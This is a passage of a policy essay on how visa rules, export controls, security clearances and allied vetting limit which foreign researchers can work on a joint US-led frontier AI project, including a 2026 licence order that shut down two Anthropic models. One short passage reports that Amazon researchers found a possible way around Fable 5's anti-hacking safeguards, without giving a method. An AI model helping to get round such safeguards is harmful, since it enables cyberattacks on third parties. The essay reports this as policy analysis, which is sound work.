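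A proclamation from May 2020, which President Biden left in force, also bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. In practice, this excludes many people from strong technical universities such as Beihang University in Beijing. CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. Policy towards other Chinese students has been erratic. In May 2025 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, promised to revoke their visas "aggressively", but by August Trump was talking about welcoming 600,000 of them.

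Restrictions on students take years to affect the supply of researchers. Most people who attend graduate school in the United States stay to work there, so a smaller intake today would mean fewer experienced foreign researchers in the 2030s. The smaller intake would hardly affect a joint project expected to finish within a few years, because nearly everyone the project needed would already have a doctorate.

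### Why has the inflow fallen?

Net migration of AI researchers to the United States has already fallen sharply. Stanford HAI's 2026 index measures net flow, the number of AI authors and inventors who move into a country minus the number who leave. The US figure fell 92%, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. India had the largest net outflow in 2025, at 16.9. The decimals suggest that these figures are averages over several months rather than annual totals, so they are more useful for showing a trend than for counting people.

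New visa policies cannot explain most of this fall. The $100,000 charge took effect only on 21 September 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the number of researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in the last year. If this is the same measure, the net inflow in 2024 was about 130, and roughly two thirds of the drop from the peak came before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The 2022 figure may have been unusually high, because the pandemic had closed consulates and delayed many moves. Technology companies also cut jobs heavily from late 2022.

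Fewer researchers appear to be moving between countries at all, rather than just avoiding the United States, whose rivals didn't gain on this measure. Canada went from a strong inflow around 2020 to a net loss of 7.1, and Germany lost 2.4. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, two of the few countries with gains, gained 3.1 and 2.1. India's outflow seems to have shrunk as well, since the index charts it on a scale that runs down to −350. Part of the apparent drop in movement could come from a delay in the data, because Zeki, which supplies it, finds people through papers, datasets and models, and a recent move may not show up until the person publishes again. Policy probably contributed to the steep fall in 2025, but these figures can't show by how much.

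Zeki's data also leave out talent in China, the largest foreign source of top researchers at American institutions. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their research staff very quickly despite the fall in arrivals, so they must have found most of their recruits among people already in the United States or through offices abroad.

### What rival countries offer

Britain's Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer, and many researchers who hold it can settle permanently after three years. In 2025 the British government created a £54 million fund to attract a few dozen leading researchers and their teams. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 people with American H-1B visas, and applicants took all the places within two days. Its November 2025 budget set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. These schemes can appeal to someone who faces decades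 in the American green card queue for Indians, but Canada's net loss in the index suggests that easier visas can't make up for lower pay and fewer leading laboratories.

China's K visa, introduced in October 2025, lets young science and technology graduates enter the country without an employer's invitation. An older programme, Qiming, recruits foreign-trained experts, especially in sensitive fields such as semiconductors. Reuters reported in 2023 that it offered housing subsidies and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, then about $420,000 to $700,000. That would be a large bonus for most scientists, but American companies have offered leading AI researchers many times as much.

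China has had little success recruiting foreign AI researchers so far. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, "only one in China made the opposite journey". This could mean Americans who moved to China, foreigners in general, or Chinese researchers who went home. The last reading is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In the group that Sheehan and Zhuang followed, only about nine stayed for each one who returned to China, and The Economist found an even higher rate of return among recent authors. The ratio therefore probably excludes returning Chinese researchers and measures how rarely anyone else moves to China.

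It also seems to count everyone working in the two countries in 2025, including people who had moved many years earlier. If so, the American lead in this count could last long after new arrivals had slowed. China's best source of experienced recruits remains its own emigrants, and a joint project in the United States would mainly have to persuade them to stay.

### Hiring researchers where they live

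An American laboratory can also use offices abroad to hire people who can't get a visa or don't want one. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Anthropic and OpenAI have offices there and in Zurich. Microsoft and Google have research laboratories in Bengaluru, and Anthropic has an office there. Not every foreign office works on frontier models, however. OpenAI set up its Zurich office in December 2024 around three well-known researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind in the same city. Meta hired all three about six months later. Neither company needed an agreement with the Swiss government to hire them.

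Companies hire more people abroad when they can't get visas for foreign workers. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied American multinationals in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024). After the annual limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, companies that relied heavily on the visas expanded their foreign offices faster than other companies did and opened new ones, especially in Canada, India and China. Glennon found similar results using the 2007 and 2008 lotteries, which denied visas to some companies by chance. For each visa the government refused, companies hired about 0.4 people abroad on average, and the most international companies hired about 0.9.

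The leading AI companies are rich and already have foreign offices, so they probably belong near the upper figure. But Glennon counted all kinds of jobs, and an extra programmer in Bengaluru does not replace a researcher who knows how to train a frontier model. Glennon also did not track the rejected applicants themselves. And people in a small office abroad miss many of the conversations in which their colleagues at headquarters solve problems.

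A company can move researchers to an office in a third country. The Financial Times reported in June 2023 that Microsoft was seeking Canadian visas to move some of its best AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. Microsoft could keep people who might have struggled to enter the United States, and Canada only had to issue the visas.

Offices are especially useful in allied countries whose citizens often go home, such as South Korea. A faster visa is unlikely to bring back people who have already turned down an American career, but a well-paid job in Seoul might interest them. OpenAI opened an office there in 2025. A joint project could also open one without making South Korea a member, though the American government would be very unlikely to allow an office in Beijing.

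## What work is closed to a foreign researcher?

A visa lets a foreign researcher work for an American project, but two bodies of American law can limit what she sees there. Classification rules protect information that the government has declared secret, and access depends on citizenship. Export controls protect technology that could help a foreign military, much of it unclassified, and inside the United States access depends mainly on immigration status. A Chinese citizen with a green card can work with export-controlled technology but can't get a security clearance, so her access to a joint project's work would depend on which kind of restriction the project imposed.

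Classification currently affects only a small part of the work at frontier laboratories. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, a job advertisement, describes a separate team that obtains clearances for employees on classified government programmes. Most of the company's researchers must be in jobs that don't require a clearance, because so many of them could never get one. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that Katrina Mulligan, who directs OpenAI's national security partnerships, told a conference that roughly half of its research team "aren't U.S. persons". In export law, that term includes people with green cards, so if Mulligan meant it in that sense, more than half of the team lacks American citizenship.

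### Who may see classified information?

A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information, which the United States grades as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves clearances for citizens. A permanent resident counts as a foreigner for this purpose, no matter how long they have lived in the country.

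The exception is the Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which lets a foreigner see specified classified information without a clearance. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, the person must have a rare skill or urgently needed expertise, and the government must generally prove that nobody with a clearance is available. The Defense Department's wording, which the compliance website ATO Pathways reproduces, also excludes anyone who represents a foreign government. A member state therefore couldn't use an LAA for a scientist it lends to the project while keeping her job open at home.

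To obtain a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) for a foreign researcher, an employer first needs either a written government decision that it may disclose the information to her or an export licence from the State Department. It also needs the endorsement of the official responsible for the contract, and a technology control plan for keeping her away from any other information. According to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from DCSA, the Defense Department agency that vets contractors' staff, she then undergoes a "Tier 5" investigation. Candidates for Top Secret clearance undergo the same kind of investigation, but she can see nothing above Secret. The authorisation covers a single project and ends with it.

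The Defense Department says that the circumstances justifying an LAA are rare. A laboratory might prove that it urgently needs one person who knows how to stabilise a very large training run, but it would struggle to prove such a need for each of several hundred researchers. An LAA would not give any of them access to Top Secret material.

Executive Order 12968 also lets a researcher with an LAA see classified information only up to the level that the US government would release to her country, and it requires that investigators be able to check the past ten years of her life. A British researcher can plausibly meet both conditions. The LAA is close to useless for a Chinese citizen, because the United States releases almost no classified information to China. An agreement between governments to release more information could therefore widen access even under the existing exception.

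DCSA does not let LAA holders see classified information from another government unless that government consents in writing. If Britain contributed secret work to a joint project, an Indian researcher with an LAA would need Britain's written consent to read it.

Citizenship makes a researcher eligible for a clearance but doesn't guarantee one. Officials decide each case under the thirteen guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), in force since 2017, which cover matters from debt to drug use. Under the guideline on foreign influence, they consider whether relatives, friends or property abroad could let another government put pressure on her. Under the guideline on foreign preference, they look for conduct that favours another country, such as concealing a foreign passport; dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone.

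Naturalisation doesn't end these inquiries. Suppose two new American citizens telephone their parents every Sunday, one calling Leeds and the other Wuhan. Officials consider which government could threaten the parents, so the calls to Wuhan count much more heavily against the woman who makes them. She can cite a spouse, children and a long career in the United States as evidence of her loyalty. But the directive requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and the Defense Department's appeal board has placed a very heavy burden of persuasion on applicants with close family in hostile countries. Some Chinese-born Americans get clearances, but a project that hired a hundred of them could not count on clearing most, or on clearing them quickly.

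### When does showing something count as exporting it?

Under US export controls, showing controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a foreign person counts as an export to that colleague's country, even if both people are in the United States. This is called a deemed export, and explaining the technology at a whiteboard can count as one. Published research is exempt, and most other technology needs no licence for most countries, so a foreigner can do a great deal of AI research without a licence.

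Under the regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident, refugee or person with asylum. The deemed-export rules therefore don't apply to green card holders, whatever their nationality. Employers can face legal claims if they are stricter than the rules require. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents as part of its export checks.

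There are two main sets of export rules. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data needed to make them. The EAR classify a foreign researcher by her most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the ITAR consider every citizenship she has ever held. A Chinese-born Canadian who works in the United States on a visa is treated as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR. Canada's membership of a joint project would not by itself change that.

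*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel, explains that when an employee's job requires a licence under the EAR, the employer has to apply for that employee individually and include a résumé. Officials use the résumé to judge the risk that she will pass the technology on, and they can attach conditions to their approval. She can't do the controlled work until they decide, and this delay is a much bigger problem for a laboratory that releases a new model every few months than for a defence contractor with a ten-year programme. Some exceptions spare citizens of partner countries this process, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens.

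The ITAR is harsher for Chinese citizens without green cards. The State Department has a policy of denying licences for them, so an application will almost certainly fail. Iranians face the same policy.

Export controls are harder to apply to an AI model than to a set of missile drawings, because the model can generate controlled information on demand. Khawam and Schnabel argue that some outputs of frontier models already count as controlled information. Someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon may receive weapons data from it, and the laboratory can't always tell in advance whether an answer will come under the EAR or the ITAR. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that laboratories may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests of models, which would close a narrow set of jobs. Until June 2026, the Commerce Department had never used these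 rules to close access to a whole model.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Before it acted against one company, the Trump administration considered barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, according to a report in The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite. The industry objected, and the executive order on AI that President Trump issued on 2 June did not include the restriction.

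A few days later the administration offered laboratories help with the same problem. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The help includes personnel vetting, threat intelligence and joint security exercises, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

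On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against use for hacking. Amazon then told the government that its researchers had found a possible way around the safeguards, according to a news report on Rep. Sam Liccardo's website. Another possible reason for alarm was that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

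On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before releasing either model to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that this included its own foreign employees. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. It disputed the reason for the order, saying that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and that other public models could find them too.

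Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something that previously required none. The Commerce Department often sends these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*), but the licence requirement applied equally to Canadians.

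The order may not have been lawful. Export rules cover the release of technology and source code, and someone who types questions into a model sees neither. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The argument about remote use would be weaker for employees who handle a model's source code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

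Other companies worried that they might be next. According to a report summarised in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that American leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. According to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, which may help explain why the government treated it so severely.

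Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted them from the export controls, along with more than 100 American institutions and those institutions' foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could legally use the more powerful model but not its safer public version. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

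This withdrawal applied only to the two models, and the department could issue another such letter at any time. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. A researcher deciding whether to move her family to San Francisco has to take that risk into account.

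The order of events in June counts against admitting states rather than hiring people. Being a citizen of an ally gave no protection from the ban. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but Lutnick made no exception for Britons, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners. When the US government began to relax the rules, it restored access for foreign employees of American companies while allied governments were still waiting to hear when they would get it. No foreign government had to do anything for those employees to regain access.

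However, none of those allies had a treaty right to the models. A membership agreement could give the member's citizens such a right, or at least require the host to consult before shutting them out. An American administration might not honour that promise in an emergency, but it would have to break the agreement to shut them out by letter, as Lutnick did.

### Four researchers and three jobs

Of two researchers, the one more restricted by one barrier can be less restricted by the other. The table shows which of three jobs each of four hypothetical researchers at a private American laboratory could do: an Indian citizen on an H-1B, a Chinese citizen with a green card, a Briton on an O-1, and a naturalised American citizen born in China. This assumes that the weapons tests are unclassified and that no order like the one in June is in force.

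| | Ordinary model research | Weapons-related testing | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian on an H-1B | Open | Needs a licence if the test could release controlled technology | At most an LAA, up to Secret |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Open | Open under export law | Closed in practice |
| Briton on an O-1 | Open | May need a licence, with some exceptions for allies | At most an LAA, with better prospects |
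| Naturalised citizen born in China | Open | Open | Open if she can get a clearance |

All four can do ordinary research, which is why American laboratories have been able to hire so many foreign researchers. Some research roles may still require a licence for the Indian or the Briton, such as those involving controlled source code.

The Chinese green-card holder can do weapons-related testing without a licence, but the Briton, a citizen of one of America's closest allies, may need one. If the Chinese researcher had an H-1B instead, the laboratory would have to keep her away from any test that might produce weapons data controlled under the ITAR, even though her loyalties and family would be the same. A laboratory more worried about real risk than legal compliance might well want to vet the green-card holder too.

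The Chinese green-card holder has full access to unclassified work but none to classified work, where the Briton can have some. The naturalised citizen has the best legal position of the four, but her chances of getting a clearance depend on her relatives and on how well investigators can check her past. A laboratory can't always keep its testing unclassified, because American law treats most information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. Foreigners with an LAA may not see that information.

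If the government classified only a few weapons tests, a joint project could assign those to cleared citizens while everyone else carried on working. NSPM-11 suggests that more of the work would be secret, because it calls for a plan that includes high-security AI computing facilities. Classifying the models themselves or the methods for training them would move nearly every job into the last column, because nearly everyone in a frontier laboratory handles one or the other.

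### What can the host fix alone?

Khawam and Schnabel want laboratories to adopt the technology control plans that defence and semiconductor companies have used for decades. Such a plan specifies who may see controlled technology, how the company protects it and how it screens and trains its staff. They would match the depth of vetting to the damage a person could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
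- Those who use unreleased models, or who test them for dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear or hacking abilities, would undergo a review of their "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there.
- The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face scrutiny that resembles SEAD 4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks.

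Laboratories would also record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a log of opened files would not include controlled information that a model generates.

This is a sensible way to treat an unclassified project because it replaces the crude test of nationality with questions about conduct and would keep licence applications to a small set of roles. But Khawam and Schnabel probably overestimate how many people could avoid the closer checks. In a laboratory where researchers use unreleased models every day, the middle group could include most of the research staff. Logs also cannot record what researchers remember when they leave.

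California law makes this vetting harder for a company to do on its own. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must describe the inquiry to that person, get their written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody wants to give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Under NSPM-11, the government could keep the sensitive file and tell the laboratory only whether to grant access. The memorandum's 120-day period ended in early October 2026. It promises assistance but gives employees no right to a decision or an appeal.

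If the whole project became classified, a technology control plan would do little to get foreign staff access. The project would still have to write these plans, because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) requires one before it grants a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). But a foreign researcher who passed every check in the plan would still lack the clearance needed to work on the project, as would a permanent resident whom the export rules had never restricted.

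Faster citizenship would deal with that problem. Congress has already waived the usual five years with a green card for some people. Foreigners who serve honourably in the American armed forces during a designated period of hostilities can naturalise without meeting that requirement, and the current period began in September 2001. Another provision lets the government waive most of the residence requirement for up to five people a year who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence. Raising that limit to several hundred and making AI researchers eligible would require an act of Congress but no negotiation with other countries.

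Not every researcher would accept fast citizenship. India, China and Japan do not let their citizens keep their nationality when they voluntarily take another, so an engineer from Bengaluru would have to give up her Indian citizenship for a project that might last five years. Those who accepted would still have to be cleared under SEAD 4, and naturalising quickly would make that harder. Years of residence in the United States give investigators colleagues to interview and records to read, and they give the applicant American ties that count in her favour. Someone who naturalised after one year would be eligible for a clearance but would have neither the record nor the ties.

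The president could also amend Executive Order 12968 to let some foreigners hold clearances. This would remove the formal bar without requiring Congress to act or researchers to become citizens. Investigators would still have to check what a 30-year-old from Munich or Seoul had done during the previous ten years, and most of the police, court and intelligence records they would need belong to her government.

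## Can a member state's own vetting open secret work to its citizens?

Governments can already rely on one another's vetting by signing a general security agreement, in which each promises to protect the other's secrets much as it protects its own and to show them only to people it has cleared. The United States has such agreements with dozens of countries. Suppose the German government wants to post a German engineer to a secret American programme. A German agency investigates her and grants her a clearance. The German embassy then sends the Americans a security assurance confirming her clearance and its level. The Americans normally accept it without repeating the investigation, but they still decide which of their secrets Germany may receive and which of those she needs for her job.

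NATO applies the same principle to its 32 members. Each government clears its own citizens for NATO secrets, and the others rely on the result.

An engineer who applies for a job on her own can't start this process. She can ask the police for a certificate, but she can't have her country's intelligence service tell a company in California whether a foreign embassy has taken an interest in her. Her government can search police, tax and intelligence records together and confirm her identity. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and would probably continue to.

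The home state can also punish someone the host can't bring to trial. Germany's constitution forbids the government to extradite its citizens to the United States. If the engineer took the project's secrets back to Munich, only a German court could try her, and it could convict her only if German law protected those secrets. A membership agreement could require every member to pass a law protecting them.

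General security agreements exist without any joint project, but membership would also give Germany a reason to sponsor the engineer and could commit the United States to releasing the project's secrets to German staff. In this example, Germany sends her to a programme whose secrets the United States has agreed to share with Germany. If she instead took a job with an American contractor on her own, she would be an ordinary foreign employee and would need a Limited Access Authorization, the rare exception that goes no higher than Secret.

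Some governments also have less experience of vetting AI engineers than others. Japan has much less than Britain, because it had no general system for clearing civilian researchers and company staff until a new law took effect in May 2025.

### Exemptions for allied employers

American export law already accepts allied vetting in some cases. The clearest examples are exemptions in the ITAR, the rules on weapons. The ITAR covers little AI research, so these exemptions matter mainly as a template for a joint project. The table summarises four of them, taken from *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* and *§ 126.7 Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

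| Exemption | Who benefits | Classified material? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance or contacts check (126.18) | Staff of any nationality at an approved foreign employer | No | A clearance from the government of the country where they work, or a check of their contacts and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Allied nationality (126.18) | Staff at such an employer who hold only NATO, EU, Australian, Japanese, New Zealand or Swiss nationality | No | Usually a non-disclosure agreement; they must be in one of those countries or the United States |
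| British and Australian dual nationals (126.18) | British or Australian citizens with a second nationality who work for approved organisations | Yes | A clearance at Secret level or above from Britain, Australia or the United States |
| Trade between the three countries (126.7) | Approved organisations and government departments in Australia, Britain and the United States | Yes, if they meet each country's security rules | The technology is not on an excluded list and stays within the three countries |

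The three exemptions in section 126.18 cover people who work for a foreign organisation. An Indian engineer on an H-1B in San Francisco needs a licence before she can see technical data covered by the ITAR. If she worked instead for a London laboratory that the State Department had approved to receive the same data, she might be able to see it there with a British clearance or after a check of her contacts. British membership could therefore open some work to an Indian citizen, as long as she worked for a British employer in Britain. A Briton who works directly for an American laboratory appears to gain nothing from any of the four exemptions.

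In the contacts check, the employer looks for regular travel to restricted countries such as China and Iran, business with people there, a home or a salary there, and continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens. The employer must keep the screening records for five years and show them to American investigators on request. Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone, but the regulation presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in the most restricted countries is a risk, unless the State Department decides otherwise.

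The State Department adopted this approach in good part because of pressure from allies. It used to make foreign companies collect details of their employees' nationality and origins, which caused friction with countries whose privacy and human rights laws discouraged such questions. It added the exemption in a final rule on dual and third-country nationals, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011). Employers can still use the clearance and contacts route only where local law prevents them from using the simpler test of allied nationality. South Korea is not on the list of allied nationalities, although MacAskill would make it a founding member of his project, so a South Korean at a German laboratory would not pass the simpler test.

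The exemption for trade with Australia and Britain came out of AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States, announced in September 2021. Congress authorised the exemption in a defence law for 2024, and it took effect on 1 September 2024, three years after the announcement. By the time the State Department issued its final rule in December 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had qualified to use it. The department refused requests to extend the main exemption beyond the territory of the three countries, because Congress had not allowed for that. A joint project with laboratories in Japan or the Netherlands would need new legislation, and a project that expected to finish in a few years could not wait three years for it.

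The Commerce Department's rules on dual-use technology are more generous. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, has long covered about three dozen countries, including South Korea and, since 2018, India. Indian citizens can therefore benefit from it even though India is not a US treaty ally. Chinese citizens have no such exception. A Chinese researcher at a British laboratory could in theory use the ITAR's contacts check, but anyone with family in China would probably fall under the presumption of risk.

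### Where recognition stops

Someone with a clearance from an allied government, such as Britain's, still can't read documents that American agencies mark NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". A treaty could reverse the default, so that staff from every member state could read project documents unless an agency gave a reason to withhold them. The United States already makes a larger exception for Britain, sharing information about nuclear weapon design under a 1958 agreement. British physicists could not get that information by applying for American jobs.

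Dual nationality narrows the exemptions further. A researcher with British and Iranian passports fails the test of allied nationality, which requires all her nationalities to be allied. The exemption for British and Australian dual nationals could still let her receive classified material if Britain had cleared her, but a French-Iranian colleague has no equivalent. Governments can negotiate exemptions for dual nationals, but so far the United States has done so for only two of its closest allies.

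A member state's own vetting also works best for citizens who have stayed at home. Britain usually expects applicants to have lived there for the past five years before it clears them for regular access to Secret material, and for the past ten years before Top Secret. If a Briton left for Berkeley at 22 and now, at 35, works in San Francisco, British records contain little about her adult life, while American investigators can already see where she has lived and worked since she arrived. Britain could add an account of her youth and family, and its formal support. For a researcher who has never left London, it could supply nearly the whole file. Membership therefore does more to open secret work to researchers who still live in their own countries than to help vet those who emigrated long ago.

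### The Genesis Mission

Allies can have all these agreements and still lack access to the computers. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that brings together federal supercomputers for AI research. The following month, the department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations. Sofi (2026) complains in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* that all of them were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The executive order described in detail how American companies could take part, but included only one sentence on foreign partners, about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

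Sofi partly blames the way the US government divides its work. AUKUS is a defence partnership whose technology programme covers AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems, but the supercomputers belong to the Department of Energy. So Australia can receive American weapons data without a licence but has no established way to request time on an American supercomputer. Sofi proposes giving allied governments the same kind of research agreement that American companies get, with advance approval for agreed priorities and separate review of more exploratory work.

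"Locked out" may be too strong, since Sofi does not describe any ally that asked for access and was refused, and more partners may join the first 24. But the case gives governments reason to doubt that general promises of friendship will get their researchers into an American facility. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London may even have a better chance of using the Genesis computers as an employee of an American company than as a citizen of an ally.

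Sofi also writes that the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's clearances, so every researcher needs vetting twice. The export rules do accept an Australian clearance as a reason to skip an export licence. But they don't oblige an American laboratory to admit the person who holds it, and they leave every other American security requirement in place, which probably explains the apparent contradiction. A useful membership agreement would have to specify which facilities and kinds of information a member's clearance covers, and how quickly the host must accept it.

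### Insider cases at AI companies

How much home vetting would improve a project's safety, if at all, depends partly on who causes the harm, and there is little public evidence about that. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Berkeley, and held a green card since 2020. His interview for American citizenship was due the following month.

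Prosecutors said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. They later alleged that he had also photographed confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting conversations, and his trial should begin in January 2027. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, his lawyers quoted prosecutors as acknowledging that they had found no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent (*OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审*, 2026).

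The judge released the former OpenAI engineer on $1 million bail in late November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* in The Jerusalem Post. The judge had earlier criticised an offer by the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles to pay any bail in full.

Even if the allegations are true, none of the usual rules would clearly have stopped him. The deemed-export rules don't restrict green card holders. A rule admitting only American citizens would have excluded him, but perhaps only for a few more months. The ITAR's contacts check covers restricted countries, which don't include Saudi Arabia, a major buyer of American weapons. A broader review, like the one for American security clearances, might have raised questions about his contacts if he had disclosed them.

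Saudi membership of a joint project would not have provided much protection either. A home state can warn the host that a third country has recruited one of its citizens, but it will not report its own recruits. The host can therefore rely on a state's vetting only as far as it trusts that government, so a Dutch assurance is worth far more than a Saudi one. Membership could reduce a government's motive to spy by giving it some of the results legally, but no project is likely to share everything with every member.

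In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. While still at Google, he secretly took roles at technology companies in China. A ban on foreigners would have kept him out, but a good check of his business ties might also have caught him. Anthony Levandowski, an American citizen who left Google to start a company that Uber bought, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project. Trump later pardoned him. Neither a ban on foreigners nor a foreign government's records would have protected Google from him.

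In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their testimony supports stronger security in general but does not show how much of the danger comes from employees, or from foreign employees in particular. Many thefts need no insider. The laboratories are nevertheless watching their staff more closely. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to look for risks inside the company.

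### Rules by nationality and rules by conduct

One argument for rules by nationality is that investigators can't check police records in Wuhan or ask Chinese intelligence whether it has approached someone. Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the government can put pressure on relatives who still live in China. A check at hiring can't detect whether a person with a spotless record will give in to such pressure years later. Anthropic warned investors that hostile states could put pressure on employees after they join. A nationality rule is also quick and cheap to apply, and an applicant can't talk her way around it.

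However, the rule is very crude, because it excludes thousands of people who would never steal anything and admits anyone with the right passport. Khawam and Schnabel, who would judge people by their conduct instead, cite a CSET estimate in Just Security that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes people who have since become citizens, so a bar on foreigners would exclude a smaller share, but the loss could still cripple a project.

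They also argue that treating every foreigner as a suspect would push researchers towards competitors abroad. The best evidence for this is *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), in which the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities, after several years of federal investigations into researchers with ties to China. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. But most of the Chinese-origin AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed through roughly the same period stayed. Suspicion probably drives some people away from a project and makes many more unhappy, and a project that needs a few dozen exceptional researchers could suffer badly from a few departures.

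Rules based on conduct are also less neutral than they seem. The ITAR's contacts check will flag most Chinese researchers with family in China but hardly any British ones, unless someone applies it with common sense.

The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether anyone can check a person's conduct. A Dutch or Australian researcher's home state can open its records, so a joint project could judge her as an individual. Nobody can check a Chinese citizen's record in this way, except for the years she has spent in countries that will share their records. If she has been in the United States since she was 22, those years may be the most relevant. A project could reasonably admit her to much of its unclassified work on that basis, while keeping her away from the model weights until it knew her better. Admitting China to the project would not change this much, because the United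 States would not trust China's assurances about its own citizens.

### Would more members make the project less secure?

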